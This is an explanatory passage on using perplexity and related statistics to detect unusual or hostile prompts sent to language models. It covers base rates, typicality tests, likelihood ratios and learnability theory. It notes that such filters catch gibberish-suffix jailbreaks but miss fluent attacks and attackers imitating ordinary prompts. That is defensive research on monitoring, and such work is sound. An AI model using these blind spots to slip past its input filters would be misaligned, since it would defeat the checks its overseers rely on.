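# Perplexity and other statistical measures for detecting prompts outside a language model's training distribution

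## What perplexity measures and what counts as outside the training distribution

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The lower the probabilities the model gives to the text's successive words, the higher the perplexity. Researchers have long used it to compare language models. More recently they have also tried using it to flag unusual prompts, on the assumption that a model should give low probability to a prompt unlike anything in its training data. This is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means distinguishing inputs that resemble a stated body of data from inputs that do not. Other OOD scores compare a model's internal representation of a text with its representations of training texts.

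Models can fail in odd ways on unfamiliar input. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it articles from CNN. It often produced the summary *All images are copyrighted*. Detecting unusual input also matters for security, because some automated attacks append a string of gibberish to a harmful request, and gibberish is improbable text. A perplexity filter takes little computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini models, notes that such a filter might add none, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

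### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

Before a language model can process a text, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to 1. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole text as a product, one factor per token:

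$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the text grows, and a long text is improbable however ordinary it is. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging. The definition in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a widely used piece of software documentation, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

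$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02 to the four tokens of a text. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.303 and 3.912, which average 2.073. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 7.95. A fair die with *k* sides has a perplexity of *k*, so the model's average uncertainty at each step was about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

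Much of that figure comes from the last token. If its probability had been 0.5 instead of 0.02, the perplexity would have been 3.56. Averaging can also hide a short anomaly in a long prompt. If the same four tokens appear in a 100-token text and the other 96 each have a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.11, only slightly above the 2.00 it would be if all 100 tokens had that probability. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over short windows and flag the prompt if any window scores too high.

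*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early test of perplexity filters, states that perplexity rises when text is not fluent, has grammar mistakes or does not follow from what came before. These properties have little to do with what a text means or what its writer wants. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example, using perplexities computed with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. "This film is good" scores 136.60, "This film is bad" scores 237.38 and "This film is goodd" scores 1044.97. Reversing the meaning less than doubled the perplexity, while a typing error that left the meaning intact multiplied it by more than seven.

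Perplexity also depends on how it is calculated. Hugging Face notes that the tokeniser directly affects it, so the perplexities of two models that split text differently are not directly comparable. The amount of preceding text available to the model at each step also affects the result. The large version of GPT-2 scores 19.44 on WikiText-2, a standard test text, when the text is split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The same model scores 16.44 on the same text when the blocks overlap by half, because most predictions then have more context.

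### Which text, and which scoring model

People use "perplexity" for three different exercises, and results from one are easily taken for results about another.

A filter on incoming prompts scores the prompt itself. For example, the Gemini researchers looked for planted instructions by computing the perplexity of emails that an assistant had retrieved.

Ren and colleagues instead scored the model's output, averaging over the output tokens only, with each token conditional on the input and the output before it. This score measures the model's confidence in its output rather than how unusual the input was. A stock phrase like the copyright notice may be quite probable to a model no matter how unfamiliar the input article is.

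The WikiText-2 figures come from the oldest use of perplexity, comparing models on the same text. A lower figure means that a model predicts that text better. It does not indicate whether a particular prompt is unusual.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) scored whole conversations, user and assistant messages together, with a model they had first trained to predict safe conversations.

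The scoring model, whose probabilities go into the formula, need not be the model that the filter protects. When the protected model is a closed commercial one, outsiders may have to use a different model for scoring. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to drop requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the guide, does not offer that setting. Anyone outside the company who wants to put a perplexity filter in front of Astra therefore has to use the probabilities of another model, which was trained on different data.

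Using a different model to compute perplexity can change the results. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a method that uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, and tests it with two scoring models. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2, which is smaller and more English-centred, tended to make detection worse, especially on multilingual texts, and raised the false positive rate by 0.061. The method kept its ranking against its main rivals. But a filter built on GPT-2 may treat an ordinary prompt in another language as unusual even though the protected model handles that language well.

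### Out of which distribution?

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give a standard formal definition. Let $p_{\text{ID}}$ be the distribution from which the in-distribution data come. The OOD inputs are then those of low density under it:

$$\mathbb{O}=\{x : p_{\text{ID}}(x)<\epsilon\}$$

The cut-off $\epsilon$ is a choice, since nothing in the data marks where "unusual" begins. Because $p_{\text{ID}}$ is unknown, a perplexity filter uses a model's estimate of it, and it uses an average per token instead of the density of the whole text. Both substitutions can introduce errors. Even with a perfect estimate, a text can have a high likelihood without being typical of its source.

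The definition also does not involve harm. A polite question in a rare dialect may be harmless but far outside the distribution, while a plainly worded request for help with a crime may be statistically ordinary. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition, because they must deviate from natural language to work. That is reasonable for gibberish but much less so for attacks in fluent prose, and the Gemini researchers expected their perplexity filter to work only against prompts that people cannot read.

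Even apart from the question of harm, researchers use "out of distribution" to mean different things. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) found little consensus on a formal definition and proposed separating background shift, a change in style or genre, from semantic shift, a change in the categories that the texts fall into. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, scores based on a language model's probabilities worked better than scores based on a classifier's confidence under background shift, but worse under semantic shift.

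Researchers also commonly distinguish near OOD inputs, which differ slightly from the training data, from far OOD inputs, which differ greatly. For their BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues counted articles from other news publishers as near and online chats and forum threads as far. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) instead defines near as the same domain with new classes, such as a new type of customer request, and far as a different domain. Near cases are typically harder to detect under either definition, but a "near OOD" score from one study may not be comparable with one from another.

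All of this takes for granted that there is a training distribution to speak of. For the BBC summariser there was: the researchers chose a dataset of BBC articles for the task and could hold any new article against it. A modern general-purpose model goes through several rounds of training, and "the training distribution" could refer to at least four things:

- the pretraining text, mostly an enormous sample of the web
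- the instruction data, which are examples of requests with good answers
- the safety data, which are examples of harmful requests and of how to respond to them
- the deployment traffic, meaning what users actually send, some of which may later become training data

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do what its training should make it refuse. If people have discussed a jailbreak online for years, it is probably in the pretraining text but probably not in the instruction data. It may or may not be in the safety data, and it is rare in the traffic. Whether it counts as OOD depends on which of these four distributions is meant.

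Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Feng and colleagues trained their own monitors on a dataset that excluded the kinds of failure they meant to test. They concede that some of those failures are not OOD relative to the pretraining text, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training. This seems a fair working assumption, though it means that their "OOD" is relative to the later data alone. Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public instruction datasets as their in-distribution data. These prompts are a sample of acceptable use and may not match the training data of the model that the filter protects. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses the cleanest case, a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain practically no typing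 errors, so the researchers could insert errors into a chosen share of the words and know that these were new to the model. However, such a model is very different from the systems people use.

Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data to check whether a prompt falls outside its distribution, because the companies do not publish the data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, but such a summary is far too coarse for estimating a density or checking whether a given kind of prompt was in the data. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from public datasets, web crawling, partners, users of products such as ChatGPT, older OpenAI models and paid professionals. It names one large public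 dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no proportions.

The summaries vary in quality between developers. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment, graded them from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. Apertus, an open Swiss model, received A and A+, so a clear and useful summary is technically possible. The researchers found no summary for another 46 models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the most opaque areas. The two years are hard to compare exactly because the index added new indicators and companies. In practice, researchers can say firmly what is outside a model's training distribution only if they trained the model themselves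 or its makers published the data.

### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a detector once somebody picks a threshold and the system flags every text above it. Recall is the share of inputs worth flagging that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither figure means much without the other.

One way to report them together is to fix the false positive rate and read off the recall. Feng and colleagues write $S(x)$ for the score of a conversation and choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that a share $\alpha$ of safe, in-distribution conversations lies above it:

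$$P_{\text{safe}}\big(S(x)>t_\alpha\big)=\alpha,\qquad R_\alpha=P_{\text{unsafe}}\big(S(x)>t_\alpha\big)$$

In the main results, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so a recall of 40% would mean that the monitor catches 40% of the unsafe conversations while flagging 1% of the safe ones.

The other common figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. If three ordinary prompts have perplexities of 5, 8 and 12 and three OOD prompts have 10, 20 and 30, the OOD prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

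AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it can be misleading for filters, which have to run at low false positive rates. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.80 and still perform very differently at a 1% false positive rate. A detector that scores 60% of hostile prompts above every safe one, and cannot tell the rest from safe prompts, catches about 60% of hostile prompts at that rate. A detector that gives hostile prompts the same distribution of scores as the highest-scoring 40% of safe prompts catches only 2.5%.

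A third figure, FPR95, has opposite meanings in the literature. Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts, and their FPR95 is the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags. If both report 10%, Hofmann's detector flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and misses 10% of OOD ones, while Ganguly's flags 10% of safe prompts and misses 5% of harmful ones. The difference is easy to overlook because lower is better in both cases.

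### When hostile prompts are rare

None of these figures depends on how common hostile prompts are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are hostile, and its filter has 60% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The filter catches 600 hostile prompts but also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990 false alarms. Under 6% of the 10,590 alarms are correct.

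That percentage is the filter's precision. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, where $\pi$ is the share of hostile inputs:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example, better recall would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 hostile prompts at the same false positive rate, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 60% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, or one harmless prompt in 1,665.

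*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this point in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. The 2022 paper found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and that rates of one in a thousand were rare.

Tests of language-model detectors tend to hide how low precision falls when attacks are rare, because their test sets contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. Their own experiments concern agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, and their detectors use records of those calls instead of perplexity, but the same arithmetic applies to perplexity filters. A detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision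 of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the precision would be 0.004. A filter with 75% recall at a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 0.893 with nine harmless inputs per attack, 0.431 with 99 and 0.070 with 999.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged prompts. If the filter blocks them, 9,990 people in the example are wrongly refused. But a weak detector can be useful as a first stage that only passes flagged prompts to a slower, better check. That check handles about 1% of the traffic, and nearly 6% of the prompts it receives are hostile, compared with 0.1% of all prompts.

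The calculation assumes that the false positive rate measured in a test will hold in use, which is doubtful. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read. They found that a detector with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.98 on held-out data still flagged roughly a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for everyday traffic. But an OOD detector is more prone to this problem than most detectors because it works by flagging unusual prompts, and a false positive rate measured on in-distribution prompts leaves out the harmless but unusual ones.

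## What theory says about likelihood as a sign of familiarity

A perplexity filter relies on the assumption that a model gives unfamiliar inputs less probability than familiar ones. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then tested the models on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihood (the probability or, for continuous data, the probability density of an input) to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images, even those used for training.

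For images, researchers usually report bits per dimension, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of each colour value. This is the counterpart of log-perplexity (the logarithm of perplexity), and lower again means less surprising. The model Glow scored 3.464 on CIFAR-10 images held out from training and 2.389 on SVHN. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so this is a large gap, averaging about 3,300 bits per image.

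Two other kinds of model gave the same result, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time, much as a language model predicts text one token at a time. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the model trained on CIFAR-10.

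### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the variance of the two datasets. The idea is easiest to see with a model that is just a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If the data it scores also have mean 0 but have variance $s^2$, their average log-density is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This rises as $s^2$ falls. Data that cluster tightly around the mean therefore score better than the data the model was fitted to.

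For a general model $p$, they approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic around a point $x_0$, and assume that the training data $p^*$ and the other data $q$ both have $x_0$ as their mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

Here $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two datasets, and $\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood. If the curvature is negative and $q$ has the smaller variance, the right-hand side is positive and $q$ gets the higher likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 do have similar means, and SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2 and 53.6 against 68.1, summed over pixels).

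The approximation is crude, as noted in the paper, and the sign is certain only for a simplified version of Glow. But it predicts that making images greyer should raise their likelihood, because doing so reduces their variance. Likelihood did rise for both datasets.

### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

More generally, high likelihood need not mean familiarity, because the most probable sequence can be unlike typical ones. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, with a total probability of 13%. The coin gives between 5 and 15 tails about 94% of the time.

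The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.11 per toss, while a sequence with 10 tails has a perplexity of about 1.38. Sequences with 5 to 15 tails range from 1.24 to 1.54. No sequence has a lower perplexity than 100 heads, so a filter that flags high perplexity will never flag it, even though anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a different coin.

The sequences that the coin nearly always produces make up its typical set. Formally, a sequence is typical if its average negative log-probability per toss is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the entropy, which is the expected value of that average. For this coin the entropy is 0.325 per toss, and its exponential is the 1.38 above. A normal distribution in many dimensions behaves the same way. Its density is highest at the mean, but in 3,072 dimensions with unit variance in each, nearly all samples lie about 55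 units from the mean.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjecture in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the house numbers resemble the run of 100 heads because they have high likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. This would explain why the model never generates anything that looks like a house number. In text, the nearest equivalent is probably a long repetition of one word or phrase, which a language model soon learns to predict from the context.

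### Testing for typicality

If typical inputs have likelihoods near a known value, a detector should flag those that are too high as well as those that are too low. The 2019 test does this for a batch of $M$ inputs:

1. Train a model on the in-distribution data, keeping some of the data aside.
2. Estimate the model's entropy $\hat{H}$ by averaging the negative log-likelihood over the training data. This gave better detection than averaging over samples from the model.
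3. Draw many batches of $M$ inputs at random from the data kept aside. For each batch, compute how far its average negative log-likelihood lies from $\hat{H}$.
4. Set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
5. Compute the same distance for the new batch, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(\tilde{x}_m)-\hat{H}\right|$$

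The test works much better on batches than on single inputs because likelihood varies a lot among ordinary inputs. A plain photograph scores higher than a busy one from the same dataset, so the scores of two datasets can overlap heavily even when their averages differ. Averaging over $M$ independent inputs divides the spread of the scores by $\sqrt{M}$ but leaves the difference between the datasets' averages unchanged.

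The share of OOD batches that the test flagged shows how much this matters:

| Model and training data | OOD data | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

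The test also flagged between 1% and 5% of in-distribution batches in these cases. It failed completely in the last row because the two datasets had almost the same distribution of likelihoods under PixelCNN, and no threshold on likelihood can separate inputs whose likelihoods match. Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of faces, had the same problem with CIFAR-10. The problem also occurs in the coin example, where a sequence with tails on exactly every tenth toss has a typical perplexity despite its obvious pattern.

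A prompt filter usually has to judge one prompt at a time. The tokens of a long prompt can partly stand in for a batch, as the 100 tosses did, although tokens, unlike tosses, depend on one another. A short prompt has few tokens to average over, and small samples can easily be unusual. Ten heads in a row, for example, happen 35% of the time with this coin. A service could instead test all the recent prompts from one account, but that would only show that the account was unusual, not which prompt was responsible. Ganguly and colleagues' *Trust The Typical* applies the idea of typicality to safety filtering, and a later section covers its results.

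### Dividing by a background model

Another correction leaves the high-likelihood inputs alone and tries to remove whatever made their likelihood high. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as having two parts: a background $x_B$, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, which carries the patterns specific to the training data. In text, the background might be common function words and the semantic part the words that carry the topic. Their score compares the model $p_\theta$ with a background model $p_{\theta_0}$:

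$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)\,p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\,p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}\approx\log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

The last step holds if both models assign about the same probability to the background, so that the background terms cancel. A low ratio suggests an OOD input. For a text of $T$ tokens, dividing the log ratio by $T$ gives the log-perplexity under the background model minus the log-perplexity under the main model.

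Suppose a prompt from the training domain has a log-probability of −40 under the main model and −70 under the background model, so its log-likelihood ratio is 30. A stock phrase might have a log-probability of −15 under both. A perplexity filter would pass the phrase as highly familiar, but its log-likelihood ratio is 0 because the main model predicts it no better than the background model does.

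The researchers trained a second copy of the model, the background model, on data in which they had replaced a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. This corruption should destroy the specific patterns and leave the general statistics intact. The AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, and from 0.089 to 0.994 with FashionMNIST and MNIST. In the second pair, likelihood had mostly followed the number of black pixels in an image, with a correlation of 0.85.

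Detection was harder on DNA, which is closer to text because it is a sequence of discrete symbols. The researchers trained a model on fragments from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases in a fragment, which is a poor indicator of whether the class is new. The ratio removed most of this dependence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate was still 47%.

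The method assumes that the background model predicts the background as well as the main model does, and the semantic part less well. The formula also treats the two parts as independent, which is doubtful for language because function words depend on the words around them. The researchers tuned the amount of corruption on examples of other OOD data or on simulated ones. The two models' errors are not guaranteed to cancel on input unlike anything in either model's training data. Researchers have also applied the ratio to fine-tuned language models, which a later section covers.

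### A perfect model would not settle it

One might hope that these failures come from imperfect models and will go away as models improve. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they will not. They start from the principle that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how one chooses to record it. Densities violate this principle. If an invertible function $f$ converts one way of recording the data into another, the density changes by a factor that depends on how much $f$ stretches the space around each point:

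$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. If we record $x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere and neither value stands out. If we record $x^3$, the density in terms of the original $x$ is $2/(3x)$, which is 0.74 for the first value and 6.67 for the second, so 0.9 now looks like the anomaly. The ranking changes even though all three versions contain the same information and all three densities are correct.

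Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of representation can give every point any density we choose. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so the typicality test also fails.

The proof does not carry over directly to language models, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, because text is discrete and relabelling discrete items does not change their probabilities. They point out that the choice of tokens, or even of language, can play a similar role. Perplexity depends on the choice of tokens because it averages over them. A string with a total probability of one in a million has a perplexity of 100 if the tokeniser splits it into three tokens, and 10 if it splits it into six.

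The likelihood ratio avoids the problem with continuous data because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. But someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh think it is better to make this guess openly than to hide it in the choice of representation.

Le Lan and Dinh also discuss the rival view that the models are at fault. If house numbers could never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them a density of zero and a simple threshold would catch them. The dispute is over whether normal data and anomalies overlap. They reply that even slight random noise in the images makes every image possible under both distributions. For prompts, some overlap seems hard to deny, since an ordinary user and an attacker can send the same words.

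### When detection is learnable

Overlap is also central to the general theory of what any detector can learn, whether or not it uses likelihood. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if the error of a learner trained only on in-distribution examples approaches the lowest error that any detector in its class can reach as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every pair of in-distribution and OOD data in a stated family, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

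One necessary condition is that the errors add up in a particular way. Let $\alpha$ be the share of test inputs that are OOD, and let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ be the errors of a detector $h$ on the two kinds of data. Then for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

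The right-hand side is normally zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on in-distribution data and one that flags everything makes none on OOD data. But if the two kinds of data overlap, any single detector must make some errors on the mixture, so the left-hand side is positive and the condition fails. The best boundary then depends on how common the OOD inputs are and what they look like, and the training data contain no information about either. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector can work for all possible distributions, and they prove a similar result for AUROC.

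If there are infinitely many possible inputs, detection can remain unlearnable even when the two kinds of data never overlap. It becomes learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of detectors contains practically every way of dividing them. Prompts up to a fixed length are finite in number, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens, so the guarantee has no practical value.

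A more useful positive result applies when the number of possible in-distribution sources is finite. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each source, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible error on that source and on every kind of OOD data that might accompany it. Learnability therefore depends on the range of OOD data expected, which is narrower for a filter meant to catch gibberish than for one meant to catch anything unusual.

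Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, partly because they also consider a weaker kind of learnability, in which the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. Under that definition, detection is learnable whenever a minimum distance $\tau$ separates in-distribution data from OOD data. The learner can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. As it sees more examples, the accepted region grows to cover the in-distribution data but never includes an OOD input. If the in-distribution data also fit within a region of limited size, a single limit on the number of examples needed holds for all cases. Without the minimum distance, detection can still be learnable if the density of either kind of data changes smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors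 may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data happen to have properties like these.

The result for separated data fits the common finding that far OOD inputs are easier to detect than near ones. It supports scores based on distances between embeddings more directly than it supports perplexity, because it concerns distance, not probability. It gives little support to either kind of score against an attacker who can imitate ordinary prompts, because the two kinds of data may then overlap.

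### A confident transformer must fail on a neighbouring string

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer can have almost the same log-perplexity on an output it gets wrong as on one it gets right. Transformers are the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

The proof builds on a theorem in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, which process each token using only that token and earlier ones. Their positional encoding must be compact, meaning that the numbers marking a token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes. According to Veličković and colleagues, most encodings in common use qualify. For any such model and any $\epsilon>0$, there is a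 $\delta>0$ such that the next-token probabilities after two prompts differ by at most $\epsilon$ whenever the prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their positions. The same $\delta$ works for prompts of every length, so in a long enough prompt, changing one token other than the last hardly affects the prediction.

Pasten and colleagues checked this by asking several language models to continue a string of 190 zeros. They also made 100 variants, each with one digit changed at random, and none of the models changed its next token for any of them. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect.

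Veličković and colleagues apply the theorem to copying. The model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol, and has to reproduce the string. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the model correctly copies a string $\alpha$ of length $N$, however large $N$ is, always giving the correct next bit a probability above $\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon$.
2. Make $N$ larger than $1/\delta$, and flip one bit of $\alpha$ to get a new string $\beta$. The two prompts now differ in a share of positions smaller than $\delta$.
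3. By the theorem, each probability changes by at most $\epsilon$. After reading $\beta$, the model therefore still gives each bit of $\alpha$ a probability above one half.
4. If the model always outputs the most probable bit, it outputs $\alpha$. The copy of $\beta$ is wrong at the flipped bit.
5. The log-perplexity of $\beta$ contains one bad term, for the flipped bit. The proof assumes that a numerical floor keeps this term finite, and averaging divides it by $N$. The other terms are almost the same as for $\alpha$, so the two log-perplexities move as close together as one likes when $N$ grows.

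If the model is certain of every bit of $\alpha$, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied $\beta$ falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, as the strings get longer. Suppose instead that the model gives each bit of $\alpha$ a probability of 0.99, whichever of the two strings it has read. At a length of 10, the perplexity is 1.01 for $\alpha$ and 1.60 for $\beta$. At a length of 1,000, it is 1.010 for $\alpha$ and 1.015 for $\beta$, although the copy of $\beta$ is just as wrong.

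The researchers tested this with a string of zeros as $\alpha$ and the same string ending in a 1 as $\beta$. They used a small transformer trained only on copying and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model with about 4 billion parameters. In both models, as the strings got longer, the probability of correctly producing the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or its answer too early, but the overall trends matched the theory.

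### Perplexity and accuracy under distribution shift

The second half of the paper concerns the choice between models. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is 70% accurate and 70% confident has a perplexity of 1.84, while one that is 80% accurate and 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.53, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. Anyone choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. The second model would need an accuracy of about 87% to match the first model's perplexity.

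To see how often this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to decide whether each contained an odd number of ones, a task called parity. They saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps and tested each version on new strings of familiar lengths and on strings of 128 bits. On the familiar lengths, log-perplexity correlated strongly with performance, at −0.94. On the 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so versions with worse perplexity tended to perform better. The most accurate version on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was also among the most confident.

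These results do not show that a perplexity filter fails to recognise unfamiliar prompts. In the copying proof, the scored text is the answer rather than the prompt, and $\beta$ need not be OOD in any sense. The parity experiment compares versions of a model on the same strings, not familiar strings with unfamiliar ones, so its positive correlation is no reason to think that a model handles high-perplexity prompts better than low-perplexity ones.

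Averaging hides a short anomaly in a long prompt, just as it hides one wrong bit in a long copy. But the theorem does not rule out a model giving an out-of-place token a very low probability, so a filter that scores short windows can still detect it. The copying result also suggests that low perplexity does not guarantee the model will handle a prompt correctly, since a model can confidently produce the answer to a slightly different prompt.

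## Controlled tests on summarisation and translation models

Summarisation and translation models make good test cases because researchers can train one on a single known dataset and then give it text from other datasets. Ren and colleagues did this with two models. They fine-tuned (trained further) PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with summaries that are usually one sentence long. They also trained an English-to-French translator from scratch on WMT15, a standard set of translated sentences.

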